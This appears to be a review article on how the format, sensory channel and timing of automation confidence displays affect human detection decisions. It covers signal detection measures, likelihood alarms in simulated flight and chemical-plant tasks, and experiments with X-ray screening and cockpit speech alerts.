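# Format, sensory channel and timing of automation confidence displays in perceptual decisions

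## What a confidence report is and how its effect on detection is measured

An automated decision aid examines the same situation as a human operator and gives its own answer. In airport baggage screening, a typical setting, the screener looks at an X-ray image and decides whether the bag holds a threat, while the aid displays a verdict such as "threat" beside the image. Some aids add a confidence level, as in "threat, 80% sure". The screener still decides whether to search the bag or let it through. Studies of confidence displays test whether people decide better with the added figure and whether it matters how the display presents it.

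*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports experiments on a laboratory version of the task, in which people searched coloured X-ray images of luggage for knives, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid was a binary alarm, which gave one of two verdicts with no degree of certainty. A graded report is a verdict that includes a degree of certainty.

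The designer of a graded report has to choose its format, sensory channel and timing. The format is the code that expresses the certainty. The screener's 80% could be given as a percentage, as odds of 4 to 1, as the word "likely", as a colour or as a position on a scale. The sensory channel could be text on a screen, a spoken message or a vibration on the skin. The display can come before the image it concerns (a prior display) or at the same time (a concurrent display).

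### Confidence in one case and reliability overall

Automation confidence is an aid's estimate of how likely its advice is to be correct in a particular case. Overall reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is correct, and experimenters usually state it once, before the task begins.

In the experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of a series of missions, and an aid recommended one. For some participants, the aid also displayed that it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the experimenters explained in training that these labels stood for 90% and 60%. The two labels appeared about equally often, so the aid was right on 75% of missions overall. The labels give participants a reason to check the less confident recommendations more carefully, which the overall figure alone does not.

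In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) gave people both kinds of information. Participants judged whether a speckled image contained more orange or more blue. The experimenters told them that the aid was 93% reliable overall, and on each trial the aid also displayed a rating, such as "Orange 2.14". The experimenters told participants that a higher rating meant a greater chance of being correct, but did not explain the scale. Given the distributions that the experimenters programmed, 2.14 stood for odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of orange, and 0.46 would have stood for 4 to 1, or 80%. The rating therefore conveyed confidence, but participants could learn its scale only from experience with the task.

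Reliability and confidence also differ when one of the two states is rare. Suppose an aid is right on 80% of threat bags and 80% of harmless ones, and one bag in ten holds a threat. Out of 1,000 bags, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 180. Its overall reliability is 80%, but only 31% of its alarms are right, compared with 97% of its all-clears. An accurate report of 80% confidence already accounts for how rare threats are. The share of alarms that are right is the aid's positive predictive value. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) varied this value alongside accuracy and sensitivity in a simulated task with 122 airport screeners, and found that the screeners' compliance with the aid depended on it.

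### Sensitivity and response bias

The share of correct answers is a poor measure of a display's effect because it combines how well the operator tells threat bags from harmless bags with how readily the operator answers "threat". Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

A yes-or-no detection task has four possible outcomes. In bag screening, answering "threat" is a hit if the bag contains a threat and a false alarm if it doesn't. Answering "clear" is a miss if the bag contains a threat and a correct rejection if it doesn't. The hit rate H is the proportion of threat bags answered "threat", and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of harmless bags answered "threat". The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F are enough to describe all four outcomes.

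Signal detection theory assumes that each bag gives the operator some amount of evidence for a threat. Bags with a threat give more evidence on average, but the amount varies from bag to bag, and the distributions for bags with and without a threat overlap. The operator answers "threat" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, use the example of a telephone that may or may not be ringing while a stereo is playing. Someone who expects an important call gets up on weaker evidence, so they miss fewer calls but make more unnecessary trips to the phone, even though their hearing is no better.

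Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the operator cannot tell the two states apart. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point where the distributions cross:

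c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

With hits and false alarms defined as above, a negative c means a lean towards "threat" and a positive c a lean towards "clear". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.50 and −0.50, so d′ is 2.00 and c is −0.50. This observer is fairly sensitive and leans towards "yes".

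Confusing sensitivity with bias leads to the wrong remedy. Quality inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in bias, so measures to restore sensitivity would not help. The same confusion can arise with a confidence display. If the display only makes screeners readier to answer "threat", hits and false alarms both rise, but sensitivity does not improve.

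The measure d′ is free of bias only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and experimenters cannot check this from yes-or-no answers alone. The z value is also not finite at 0% or 100%, so experimenters apply small corrections when a participant has no misses or no false alarms. These corrections affect the results more when a rate is based on few trials.

### What an ideal user would do with the report

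An ideal user of the aid combines the evidence from the image and the report. This is easiest to calculate in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the bag holds a threat. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, so it adds a term to the log odds.

Suppose a screener has a d′ of 1.5 and, for now, that threats are as common as harmless bags. Let x be the evidence from the image, measured in standard deviations from the neutral point and positive towards "threat". If the evidence is normally distributed with equal width for threats and harmless bags, the image contributes log odds of d′ × x. The aid's report contributes ln[p/(1−p)], where p is its stated confidence that a threat is present. If the image looks slightly harmless, with x at −0.4, it contributes −0.6, while a report of 80% confidence contributes ln 4, or 1.39. The total of 0.79 corresponds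 to a 69% chance of a threat, so the ideal screener answers "threat" even though the image alone suggested a harmless bag.

An ideal user does equally well whether the report comes before or after the image, because adding the two in either order gives the same sum. Format makes no difference to anyone who can convert between 80%, "4 to 1" and log odds of 1.39, which are the same quantity in three notations. The sensory channel makes no difference either, as long as the message arrives intact. If one display beats another in an experiment, the cause must be a human limit (of attention, memory, arithmetic or time) or a misreading, as when someone takes "likely" to mean 65% but the aid's figure was 80%.

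The argument assumes that the screener's own sensitivity is fixed, but a person who has already read "clear, 95% sure" may search the image less carefully. That is also a human limit, but it affects the evidence itself. The simple sum also requires that the aid and the operator err independently. Bartlett and McCarley ensured this by having the computer draw the aid's evidence at random from its own distributions. In their cover story, the aid tested the chemistry of a mineral sample that participants judged by eye. A baggage aid that works from the same X-ray image as the screener may well misjudge the same difficult bags, in which case its agreement is weaker evidence than its stated confidence suggests.

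There is an equivalent way to describe the ideal user that does not require anybody to add logarithms. The total log odds favour "threat" whenever x exceeds −ln[p/(1−p)]/d′. So the screener can judge the image alone and simply move the criterion according to the aid's output. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this account of aided detection in 1985, and it is known as the contingent criterion strategy. Its optimum is

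c = −ln[p/(1−p)]/d′

where p is the probability that the advice is right and a negative c means a lean towards the advice, whichever verdict that happens to be. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the general rule behind it, in which the best criterion is the logarithm of the prior odds divided by d′. The aid's confidence takes the place of the prior odds. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a journal article, applies the same rule to aided tasks.

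Because the formula divides by d′, operators with a higher d′ should shift their criterion less. At 80% confidence, the optimal c is −0.92 for an operator with a d′ of 1.5 and −0.46 for one with a d′ of 3. Higher confidence calls for a larger shift. For the first operator, the optimal c is −0.27 at 60% confidence and −1.46 at 90%. When p is below one half, the optimal c is positive, so the operator should lean away from the advice. After the alarm that was right only 31% of the time, the optimal c is +0.54, even though the alarm has tripled the chance of a threat.

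The relative severity of the two errors also adds to the log odds. If missing a threat were four times as bad as a needless search, the ideal screener would add another 1.39 to the log odds for "threat". The criterion after "threat, 80% sure" would then be twice as far from neutral, and the criterion after "clear, 80% sure" would be neutral. The formula without this term fits tasks where both errors are equally bad, as in one of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, which gave 5 points for a correct answer and took away 5 for an error of either kind.

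Suppose a screener with a d′ of 1.5 checks 1,000 bags, half of them with threats, using an aid that is 80% sure on every bag and right on 800 of them. Working alone with a neutral criterion, the screener gets 77% right. Copying the aid gives 80%. With c at −0.92, the screener accepts about 762 of the aid's 800 correct verdicts and overrules about 86 of its 200 wrong ones, for 848 correct decisions, or 85%. The screener and the aid do better together than either does alone because the screener overrules the aid mainly when the image is unusually clear.

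People may not work this way. Bartlett and McCarley cite several experiments in which operators moved the criterion in the right direction but too little. They also point out that deference, where operators adopt the aid's answer on some trials and ignore it on the others, would also produce a lean towards the advice.

### The same decisions under two scoring rules

An experimenter must decide what counts as a signal before computing H and F, and studies of aided detection do this in two ways. The choice determines whether good use of an aid is measured as bias or as sensitivity.

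In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the signal is correct advice. A hit means accepting a recommendation that was right, and a false alarm means accepting one that was wrong. Sensitivity measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and a negative c means they tend to agree with the aid. Bartlett and McCarley instead scored trials by the true state of the image, with orange as the signal. A hit is an "orange" answer to an orange-dominant image, whatever the aid displayed, and a negative c means people tend to answer "orange".

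The two rules give different values of d′ for the same 1,000 bags. One rule scores responses by whether the advice was right. The screener accepted 762 of 800 correct verdicts and 114 of 200 wrong ones, which gives a c of −0.92 and a d′ of 1.5, the same d′ as without the aid. The other rule scores responses by the bag's true state. The screener caught 381 of the 400 threats that the aid flagged and 43 of the 100 that it passed, or 424 out of 500. The screener also raised false alarms on 57 of the 100 harmless bags that the aid flagged and 19 of the 400 that it cleared, or 76 out of 500. This gives a d′ of about 2.06 and a c of zero, because the screener's leans towards "threat" and towards "clear" cancel out.

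| Trials scored by | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the advice was right | 95% | 57% | 1.5 | −0.92 (negative = towards the advice) |
| Whether the bag held a threat | 85% | 15% | 2.06 | 0 (negative = towards "threat") |

Both rows contain the same decisions. Under the upper rule, the aid seems to have biased the screener without improving sensitivity. Under the lower rule, it seems to have improved sensitivity and left no bias. Both descriptions are correct, so a statement such as "the display changed bias but not sensitivity" is unclear unless the reader knows which rule was used.

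For true-state figures, the joint hit rate is the aid's hit rate times the operator's hit rate after "threat", plus the aid's miss rate times the operator's hit rate after "clear". The joint false-alarm rate has the same form, with the aid's false-alarm rate and one minus that rate as the weights. (The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's paper misprints the second weight and also puts a minus sign between the two terms of c.) Splitting true-state trials by the aid's verdict reveals the hidden shift in bias. In the example, c is −0.92 after "threat" and +0.92 after "clear", with negative values favouring "threat" in both cases. This is one reason Bartlett and McCarley reported bias in this split form.

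The division in the table holds only while confidence stays at one level. Suppose the aid is 90% sure on half the trials and 60% sure on the rest, and the screener shifts their criterion ideally for each. Within each level, advice-based scoring still gives a d′ of 1.5, and only c changes. When the two levels are pooled, d′ rises to about 1.72 because the screener accepts the better advice more often than the worse. A screener who knew only the overall 75% would score 1.50 on the same trials. Under true-state scoring, d′ is 2.04 with case-by-case confidence and 1.87 with only the overall figure. Case-by-case confidence can therefore raise measured sensitivity under either rule, but detecting this with advice-based scoring requires comparing people who had the information with people who lacked it. Comparing high-confidence with low-confidence trials within one group will show only a change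 in bias, however well that group uses the display.

Advice-based scoring also has a practical weakness: its false-alarm rate is calculated only from trials where the aid was wrong, and a good aid is rarely wrong. An aid that is right 93% of the time errs on about seven trials in a block of 100, so one changed answer moves the rate by about 14 percentage points. The vehicle aid's reliability was set at 75% partly to address this problem, since it then gave 25 wrong recommendations in every 100.

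The difficulty with true-state scoring is that accuracy changes very little near the optimal criterion. In the earlier example of an aid that is always 80% sure, if the format led the screener to take 80% for 65%, the criterion would move only to −0.41, less than half as far towards the advice as it should. Joint accuracy would fall from 85% to 83%, and true-state d′ would fall by about 0.16, from 2.06 to 1.90. A small experiment could easily miss that change, even though the screener has grossly misread the display and the criterion is off by half a standard deviation.

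## Graded reports compared with two-state alarms

The choice between percentages, odds and words matters only if operators use the certainty these codes express. A screener who responds the same way to "threat, 60% sure" and "threat, 95% sure" would do equally well with a plain "threat". Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing a binary alarm with a likelihood alarm, which has three or more levels of probability for the event. In the simplest likelihood alarm, silence or a green light means nothing seems wrong, a yellow warning means there may be a problem, and a red alarm means there probably is one.

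Designers often set the threshold of a binary alarm low so that it misses few real events. If such events are rare, most alarms are then false, and operators start to ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The usual argument for likelihood alarms is that if the same alarms were split into yellow for less likely events and red for more likely ones, operators could ignore mostly false alarms.

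### Operators who see only the alarm

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, gave 30 students a simulated flight with two main tasks, tracking a target and managing fuel. An engine alarm went off on a second monitor to the student's right 100 times in each 30-minute session. To answer it, the student had to leave the main tasks, press a key and read the engines' oil temperature and pressure. In one session the alarm was binary, and 18 of the 100 alarms were true. In the other, 84 were yellow warnings, 4 of them true, and 16 were red "DANGER" alarms, 14 of them true. The experimenters told the students beforehand how likely each kind of alarm was to be true.

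Students answered 56% of the true alarms and 54% of the false ones with the binary alarm, and 80% and 27% with the likelihood alarm. If a hit means answering a true alarm, these averages correspond to a d′ of 0.05 with the binary alarm and 1.45 with the likelihood alarm. Bias (c) is about −0.1 with both, which indicates a lean towards answering. Grading therefore greatly improved sensitivity and hardly changed bias. Bustamante's thesis, *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload* (2005), also reports higher sensitivity with the likelihood alarm, but it describes 30 students doing the same kinds of task and is probably based on the same experiment.

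The design guaranteed a d′ near zero, because true and false binary alarms looked and sounded exactly alike and students saw no engine readings until they had answered. With the likelihood alarm, they could use the color to decide, and the published rates imply that they answered about 96% of the red alarms and 25% of the yellow ones. The red alarm also had a higher-pitched tone, so some of that difference may come from urgency. This is good evidence that people will use a coarse grading when they have no other basis for choosing, unlike a baggage screener, who can see the X-ray image.

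The likelihood alarm helped much less when most alarms were true. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, divided 40 students into four groups on a similar set of flight tasks. The groups differed in whether the alarm was binary or graded by likelihood, and in whether the probability of an engine malfunction was 10% or 90%, which also set the alarm's reliability. At 10%, accuracy rose from 0.51 with the binary alarm to 0.77 with the likelihood alarm, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. At 90%, accuracy was 0.50 with both alarms. Averaging the hit and correct-rejection rates from Bustamante and Bliss's experiment gives almost the same two figures as the 10% condition.

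The bias scores explain the 0.50. A student who answers every alarm gets the maximum bias score of 1, and both groups averaged 1.00 at the 90% malfunction rate. Answering every alarm is right for all the true alarms and none of the false ones, which averages to 0.5 even though about nine answers in ten are justified. At the 10% rate, mean bias was also nearly the same with the two alarms, at 0.41 and 0.43, but the standard deviation was 0.37 with the binary alarm and only 0.12 with the likelihood alarm. The finding of no effect on bias therefore applies only to the average, since some students evidently answered most binary alarms and others very few, while students with the likelihood alarm behaved much more alike.

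Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) compared alarms prone to false alarms with alarms prone to misses. Grading improved accuracy when the system was prone to false alarms, and it also reduced the bias towards answering false alarms. Swanson's *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (2010) describes a similar 2009 result by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, in which the likelihood alarm helped only with the false-alarm-prone system. This is as one would expect, because a miss-prone alarm produces few false alarms to sort out, and grading its alarms doesn't help with the events it misses.

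### More levels or a better threshold

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), part of a Berlin group, studied the same problem in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, using a simulated chemical plant. Participants responded to alerts while doing a second task. They trusted the likelihood alarm more than the binary one, complied with it more, and performed better on both tasks when using it. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report the underlying rates in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. The binary alarm was right 43% of the time, and participants answered about 70% of its alerts. The likelihood alarm's red alerts were right 88% of the time, and participants answered 99% of them. Its yellow alerts were right 29% of the time, and participants answered 31% of them.

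In the follow-up experiment, 44 students worked with an alarm that had two, three or four stages, including the green light. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container of chemicals, with no information about it except the alarm, while also calculating orders for new supplies. Each system issued 68 alerts for 100 containers, whatever its number of stages.

| Alarm | Alerts answered | Share of each type that was true |
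|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 38 of 68 red | 43% |
| Three stages | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 88%, 29% |
| Four stages | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 88%, 50%, 18% |

Participants made about 35 wrong decisions per 68 alerts with two stages, 22 with three and 18 with four, as calculated from the rates in the table. Nearly all of the drop from two stages to three came from unnecessary repairs, which fell from about 22 to 11. Differences between the systems in misses and in performance on the ordering task were not statistically significant.

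The fourth stage improved participants' performance, though it would not have helped an ideal user. Both kinds of error lost participants two points, so the best policy was to answer an alert only if it was more likely true than false. With three stages, that means answering red alerts and ignoring yellow ones, which gives 17 errors. Four stages also give 17, because amber alerts were true half the time and answering them made no difference. Participants did better with four stages because they responded differently to the yellow alerts. People tend to answer a share of alerts that roughly matches the share that is true, a pattern called probability matching. Participants did this with the three-stage system's yellow alerts, but they almost completely ignored the four-stage system's yellow alerts, which were less reliable.

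Wiczorek and colleagues saw that this was a problem for their conclusion. If people treat yellow like green and amber like red, they are using the four-stage alarm as a binary alarm with a higher threshold. Such an alarm would have issued 34 alerts in their experiment, about 23 of them true, and a participant who answered every alert would also have made 17 errors.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared three-stage and four-stage likelihood alarms with low-threshold and high-threshold binary alarms, again with a second task. The joint sensitivity of operator and alarm was better with the four-stage system and the high-threshold binary alarm than with the low-threshold binary alarm, but the three-stage system brought no improvement. The high-threshold binary alarm also led to the fewest misses by operator and alarm together, even though such an alarm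 misses more events on its own. A large part of the advantage of likelihood alarms in the earlier studies may therefore have come from comparing them with binary alarms whose thresholds were badly placed.

### Operators who can examine the evidence themselves

The benefit of grading is harder to find when operators can also see what the aid is judging. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, ran two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. One version of the aid signalled either "conflict" or nothing, and the other added an intermediate level for uncertain cases. The binary aid made as many false alarms as misses in the first experiment, and four false alarms for every miss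 in the second.

Adding a third alarm level did not improve the pilots' sensitivity (d′) in either experiment. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two. In the second, the three-level alarm reduced sensitivity when the tracking task was difficult.

However, the two alarms differed in more than the number of levels. Wickens and Colcombe's table of events shows 46 alerts with the binary alarm and 58 with the three-level alarm in the first experiment, and 58 and 62 in the second. The graded version therefore interrupted pilots more often, especially in the first experiment, where tracking suffered. Its top level was also hardly more reliable than the binary alarm. It was right 81% of the time against 78% in the first experiment, and 71% against 72% in the second. The intermediate alerts marked aircraft passing at three or four miles, which pilots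 also found hard to judge, and about half of these alerts were true. Someone who followed the aid's best guess would have been right 75% of the time with the binary alarm and about 70% with the three-level one. The result is a fair test of that particular alarm, but it is little evidence about the effect of adding certainty levels to an otherwise unchanged aid.

Swanson's thesis has a similar complication. In her experiment, 115 students in five equal groups looked for one abnormal shape among five simulated cells, with no second task. One group had no aid, one had a binary aid and three had graded aids. All the aids had a d′ of 2. The binary aid gave a verdict on every trial and was right 84% of the time. The graded aids gave a verdict only when the evidence was strong enough and otherwise showed a neutral message. They gave verdicts on 82%, 64% and 47% of trials, and those verdicts were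 right 90%, 94% and 96% of the time, respectively.

Aided students did better than unaided ones. The graded groups did slightly better than the binary group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15), and no spacing of the thresholds was clearly better than the others. The thesis measures sensitivity with S′, which does not assume normal distributions. It reports agreement with the aid in place of c, and agreement did not differ significantly either. Swanson's data suggest an advantage of about one-third of a standard deviation, but with groups of this size, the comparison would usually have missed an advantage smaller than about two-thirds.

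The graded aids also left out information that the binary aid supplied. The most cautious one gave no verdict on 53% of trials, although its evidence on those trials would have pointed to the right answer 73% of the time. A report such as "abnormal, 60% sure" would have kept that information. Swanson's experiment compared frequent, moderately accurate verdicts with rarer, highly accurate ones, so the near-tie does not mean that her students ignored certainty.

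In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers varied how much of the AI's confidence people saw but kept its answers the same. They asked 135 online participants to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the AI's top choice, while the other saw all 16 categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Each participant worked with one of three image classifiers. On average, one performed worse than people, one about as well and one better.

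Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. People who saw confidence were also less likely to change their answers with the best classifier and more likely to with the worst. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration explains the harm, since the worst classifier's stated confidence was the furthest from its actual accuracy. But accuracy and calibration varied together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

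Two features of the study make these effects less certain. The shaded display showed the AI's second and third choices as well as its confidence, and a good second choice is useful in a task with 16 possible answers. The confidence intervals are also about as narrow as they would be if the several thousand trials in each comparison were independent, but they were not, because each person contributed 192 trials and saw only one kind of display. An analysis that accounted for differences among the roughly 20 people in each group would probably give wider intervals, and the 14% gain might no longer be distinguishable from zero.

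### The metro X-ray study

The most recent of these experiments is also the closest to baggage screening. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had graduate students search X-ray images for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, with forbidden items in 30% of the images. A binary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and a four-level alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe". In a third condition, called automated decision, the aid hid the images it classified as safe and the students checked the rest. Each student used all three aids at a single reliability level of 70%, 80% or 90%, with no second task. This is a cleaner comparison than Swanson's or Wickens and Colcombe's because the four-level alarm subdivided the binary alarm's verdicts without changing how many bags the aid flagged.

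Each reliability group had only six people. With the binary alarm, participants' d′ rose with the aid's reliability and stayed above the aid's own d′ throughout. With the four-level alarm, participants' d′ rose from 70% to 80% reliability and then fell. At 90%, mean d′ was 1.87 with the four-level alarm, compared with about 2.84 with the binary alarm and 2.56 for the aid alone. The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. Zhou did not report c, and left automated decision out of the d′ analysis because hiding images changes the task. At 90% reliability, participants rated automated decision as the most reliable of the three.

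Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable aids and that binary alarms suit highly reliable ones. The evidence for graded alarms is weak. It consists of trust ratings and interviews, and none of the rating differences at 70% reliability was significant. Judging by the variability in Zhou's analysis, a sample of six people would usually have missed a difference in d′ smaller than about 0.8. For comparison, the screener in the earlier example who mistook 80% confidence for 65% lost only 0.16 in d′.

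The drop at 90% is significant even in this small sample, but it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it. Each participant saw about 30 forbidden items with each alarm, and finding 29 rather than 30 lowers d′ by nearly 0.5, so a few lapses could account for much of the gap. Zhou recruited 21 people but analysed only 18, and explains only one of the three exclusions. The online abstract of *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* reports a significant overall effect of alarm type (F = 10.88), but the full paper reports no significant effect (F = 0.93).

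The instructions may also have mattered. They described "Danger" as a confident judgement in both versions, but at 70% reliability it was right only half the time with the binary alarm, compared with 9 cases out of 13 with the four-level alarm.

### Does grading help because of a competing task?

One explanation for the mixed results is that grading helps when a second task competes for attention. An operator who knows which alerts are serious can leave the other task for those and ignore the rest. Wiczorek and colleagues interpret the earlier literature similarly, but they name two conditions, a high workload from concurrent tasks and a system prone to false alarms. The alarm studies allow a rough check of both.

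| Study | Second task | Binary alarms that were true | Top-level alarms that were true | Effect of grading on the alarm task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bustamante and Bliss | Yes | 18% | 88% | Large gain |
| Clark and Bustamante, 10% malfunctions | Yes | About 10% | – | Large gain |
| Clark and Bustamante, 90% malfunctions | Yes | About 90% | – | None |
| Wiczorek and Manzey | Yes | 43% | 88% | Gain |
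| Wiczorek and colleagues | Yes | 43% | 88% | Gain, through fewer false alarms |
| Wickens and Colcombe | Yes | 78% and 72% | 81% and 71% | None, with some costs |
| Swanson | No | 84% | 90–96% | Not significant |
| Zhou, 70% and 80% reliability | No | 50% and 63% | 69% and 77% | Not significant |
| Zhou, 90% reliability | No | 79% | 89% | Loss |

The presence of a second task does not fully account for the pattern. Every clear gain comes from an experiment with a second task, but two rows with a second task show no gain. Clark and Bustamante's students had the same flight tasks at both malfunction rates, and grading helped only at the low rate. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots had a demanding tracking task, and making it harder exposed the disadvantages of the three-level alarm.

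The third and fourth columns fit better. Grading helped when most binary alarms were false and the top level was far more reliable. It helped little when the binary alarm was already right most of the time or when the top level was only somewhat more reliable. The experiments without a second task all fall into this group, so their weak results are almost no evidence about whether the second task was needed. The noisy-image study is mild evidence that it wasn't, since its participants had no second task and still seemed to benefit from the best classifier's confidence.

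Some direct evidence supports the competing-task explanation. In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, the likelihood alarm's advantage in answering true alarms was greater during high workload, when students flew manually and dealt with pump failures. Wickens and Colcombe cite a similar 1988 finding by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz. Wiczorek and Manzey let some participants check alerts against the raw data. This option hurt performance on the second task with the binary alarm but not with the likelihood alarm, as one would expect if grading saves people from checking every alert.

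But the saving did not appear reliably. In the follow-up on the number of stages, participants did no better on orders with a likelihood alarm, perhaps because they were already ignoring nearly half of the binary alerts. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no advantage for the likelihood alarm in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* when they made checking more costly, although avoiding needless checks should help most in that case.

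Graded alarms probably help more in some settings when people have a second task, but none of these experiments compared the same graded and two-state alarms with and without a second task. If a baggage aid is right about most of the bags it flags, the alarm studies give little reason to expect that adding a few levels of certainty would help screeners much, whether or not they are busy with something else.

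## Visual, spoken and tactile confidence displays

A screener's eyes are already busy with the X-ray image, so a designer might prefer to deliver the aid's confidence by sound or touch. Wickens and Colcombe describe two theories of attention that predict different effects of using sound. Multiple resource theory holds that people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, so a spoken report should interfere less with a visual task than a visual report would, and performance should improve on both that task and the one the report concerns. Auditory preemption theory holds that a sudden sound pulls attention towards whatever it announces, so performance should improve on the task the sound concerns but get worse on the other.

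### Likelihood in colour and in speech

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested a graded alarm in both channels. The participants' main task was tracking, which was either easy or hard. They also monitored four numbers and decided whether they indicated a signal. An automated monitor reported the likelihood of a signal using four levels, listed as follows by Colcombe (2006) in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*.

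| Level | Colour | Synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | White | Silence |
| Second | Green | "Possible signal" |
| Third | Yellow | "Likely signal" |
| Highest | Magenta | "Urgent signal" |

In Colcombe's account, the alarm used either colour or speech and had either two or four levels. Neither the channel nor the number of levels affected tracking. The channel did not affect the number task either, but when tracking was hard, participants did better on that task with the four-level alarm than with the two-level one.

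Colcombe's summary gives no margin of error, so "no difference" may only mean that any difference was too small for the experiment to detect. The spoken scale also mixes probability ("possible" and "likely") with how quickly someone should act ("urgent").

### Why colour and speech are hard to compare

A spoken "likely signal" and a yellow light differ in how they convey meaning and in timing, as well as in sensory channel. The phrase is ordinary English but vague, while the operator has to learn what yellow means. The phrase also takes time to hear and doesn't persist. A light can appear at once and stay on, so an operator who was busy can look at it again.

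Speech may do better than colour because people understand "likely" more easily than yellow, or worse because they can check a colour twice. The two could also tie because an advantage of hearing cancels out the disadvantage of having only one chance to catch the message. Sorkin and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that it is unimportant whether people see or hear the display.

A second problem is that a channel can improve performance without improving how people use confidence information. If speech is only better than colour at getting attention, it will help a binary alarm as much as a graded one. An experiment can show that people use spoken confidence better only if adding confidence helps more in speech than in colour, which is an interaction between channel and grading.

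### Speech and colour in the cockpit

Wickens and Colcombe also varied the sensory channel in the cockpit experiments where a third alarm level did not improve sensitivity (d′), which measures how well pilots told real conflicts from safe passes. Either a synthetic voice said "conflict conflict" for the top level and "traffic traffic" for the intermediate one, or the border of the traffic display turned red or amber. Each experiment had 12 pilots, who all used both channels.

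| Errors made by the binary aid | d′ with speech | d′ with colour |
|---|---|---|
| As many false alarms as misses (first experiment) | 2.14 | 1.37 |
| Four false alarms for every miss (second experiment) | 3.41 | 3.34 |

The advantage of speech in the first experiment is large, between about 0.5 and 1.0 based on the reported statistics. It was probably not due to pilots overlooking the colour, because in a preliminary test with six people, Colcombe found that they responded faster to the colours (489 milliseconds) than to the words (572 milliseconds).

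However, pilots could see the alert level in both conditions, so the comparison was not purely between hearing and sight. According to Colcombe's dissertation, the symbol of the aircraft concerned also changed colour when the voice spoke. The "speech" condition therefore combined a voice with a coloured symbol, while the "colour" condition combined a coloured border with a coloured symbol.

Eye tracking showed that pilots looked at the traffic display more, and at the tracking task less, when the alerts were spoken. They may have detected conflicts better because they examined the aircraft more closely, rather than because they understood the alert better. The d′ values in the first experiment are consistent with this. Pilots did about as well with coloured alerts as the binary aid did alone (d′ = 1.33), and clearly better than the aid with spoken alerts. But the eye-tracking analysis pooled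 both experiments, and the large gain appeared in only one. Colcombe suggests a different explanation for the same data, that pilots found a coloured alert easier to combine with a visual display and so needed to look at the display less.

The difference of 0.07 in the second experiment was surprisingly close to statistical significance. Each pilot judged about 320 aircraft per channel, so random error alone should give the average difference a standard error of about 0.10, but the F value in Colcombe's dissertation implies about 0.03. One of the published figures may be wrong. Even with the larger standard error, an advantage as big as the one in the first experiment would be very unlikely.

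Tracking and response times did not differ between channels in the first experiment, which Wickens and Colcombe take as support for multiple resource theory. In the second, pilots responded 0.6 seconds faster to spoken alerts, but their tracking error was 5% higher, as preemption predicts. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that preemption dominates when alerts become more frequent. This is plausible, but neither difference was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.09).

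The interaction matters more for confidence displays, but it was not significant for d′ in either experiment, so the third alarm level was not detectably more useful in speech than in colour. With 12 pilots, though, the experiments would usually have missed an interaction smaller than about 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The other measures give some reason to avoid graded colour alerts when the eyes are busy. In the first experiment, adding the third level harmed tracking mainly when the alerts were visual. In the second, it slowed responses to visual alerts when tracking was difficult.

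Colcombe's dissertation includes two more experiments, again with 12 pilots each, in which mental arithmetic replaced tracking. Pilots calculated the differences between their current and desired heading, altitude and airspeed, then reported all three answers. They heard the numbers in one experiment and saw them in the other.

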